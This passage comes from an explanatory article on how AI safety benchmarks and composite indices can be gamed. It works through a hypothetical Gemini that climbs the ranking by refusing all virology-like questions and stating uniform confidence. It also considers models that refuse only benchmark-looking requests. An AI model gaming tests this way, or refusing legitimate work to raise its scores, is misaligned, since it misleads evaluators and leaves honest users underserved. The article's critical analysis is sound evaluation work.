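With so few participants, the 95% interval for the last row runs from about 28% to 68%. The participants had also volunteered to explore a dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues designed to be self-explanatory, with a description and a source for every test. Someone who sees only "34.8, the safest model" in a headline or an advertisement probably understands less.

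Companies have reason to encourage that reading. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned of companies promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the largest risks differ only marginally.

### Training for the test

A measure tends to get worse once people use it as a target (Goodhart's law). The CAIS index is vulnerable to this because some of its components are much easier to improve than others.

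Take Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came sixth in May 2026 with an average of 57.7. Google could train it to refuse anything that looks like a hazardous virology question, which would bring that score from 99.5 to about 0. It could also train the model to state the same confidence for every exam answer, equal to its overall accuracy. The calibration error would then fall to roughly 5, even though the stated confidence would no longer help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. The new average would be

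(68.0 + 0 + 5 + 53.8 + 55.7 + 18.8) / 6 = 33.6

That would put Gemini in first place, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, though Gemini would be as easy to attack and as likely to lie as before. There is no evidence that Google or anyone else has done this, and rivals could copy the trick, but the example shows how little a developer would need to change to move up the ranking.

Cruder cheating, such as training a model on the published questions, seems to have had little effect on EuroSafeAI's results. Models that had memorised the right responses should do much worse when the wording changes, but the largest drop was only about three points, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model lost another 17 points when the same requests appeared in simulated deployments. It may have learned to refuse requests that look like benchmark questions, or it may just find longer and more complicated situations harder to judge.

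Defenders of public scores can reply that training for a test isn't always bad. A closed model that starts refusing hazardous virology questions becomes harder to misuse, whatever its developer's motive. Ren and colleagues see setting goals for developers as one of the main purposes of a benchmark. Public scores also let customers and journalists put pressure on companies that publish little about safety. Mistral's last place on every composite score is awkward for the company, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that it improve its benchmark results.

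So far there isn't much evidence that this pressure works. Grok's harm score in text adventures fell sharply, as one would hope, but nobody outside xAI knows why. Of the eight companies the institute graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, one improved, three stayed the same and four got worse. Its reviewers use absolute standards, but the institute added two indicators between the editions, so part of the decline may come from the change in method. The companies might also have done even worse without public grades.

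How useful the pressure is depends on what a company has to do to improve its score. Doing better against new attacks on Agent Red Teaming requires an agent that is harder to attack, and doing better on MASK's private questions probably requires a model that lies less. The virology and calibration components are weaker because a model can improve on both while becoming less useful to honest users.
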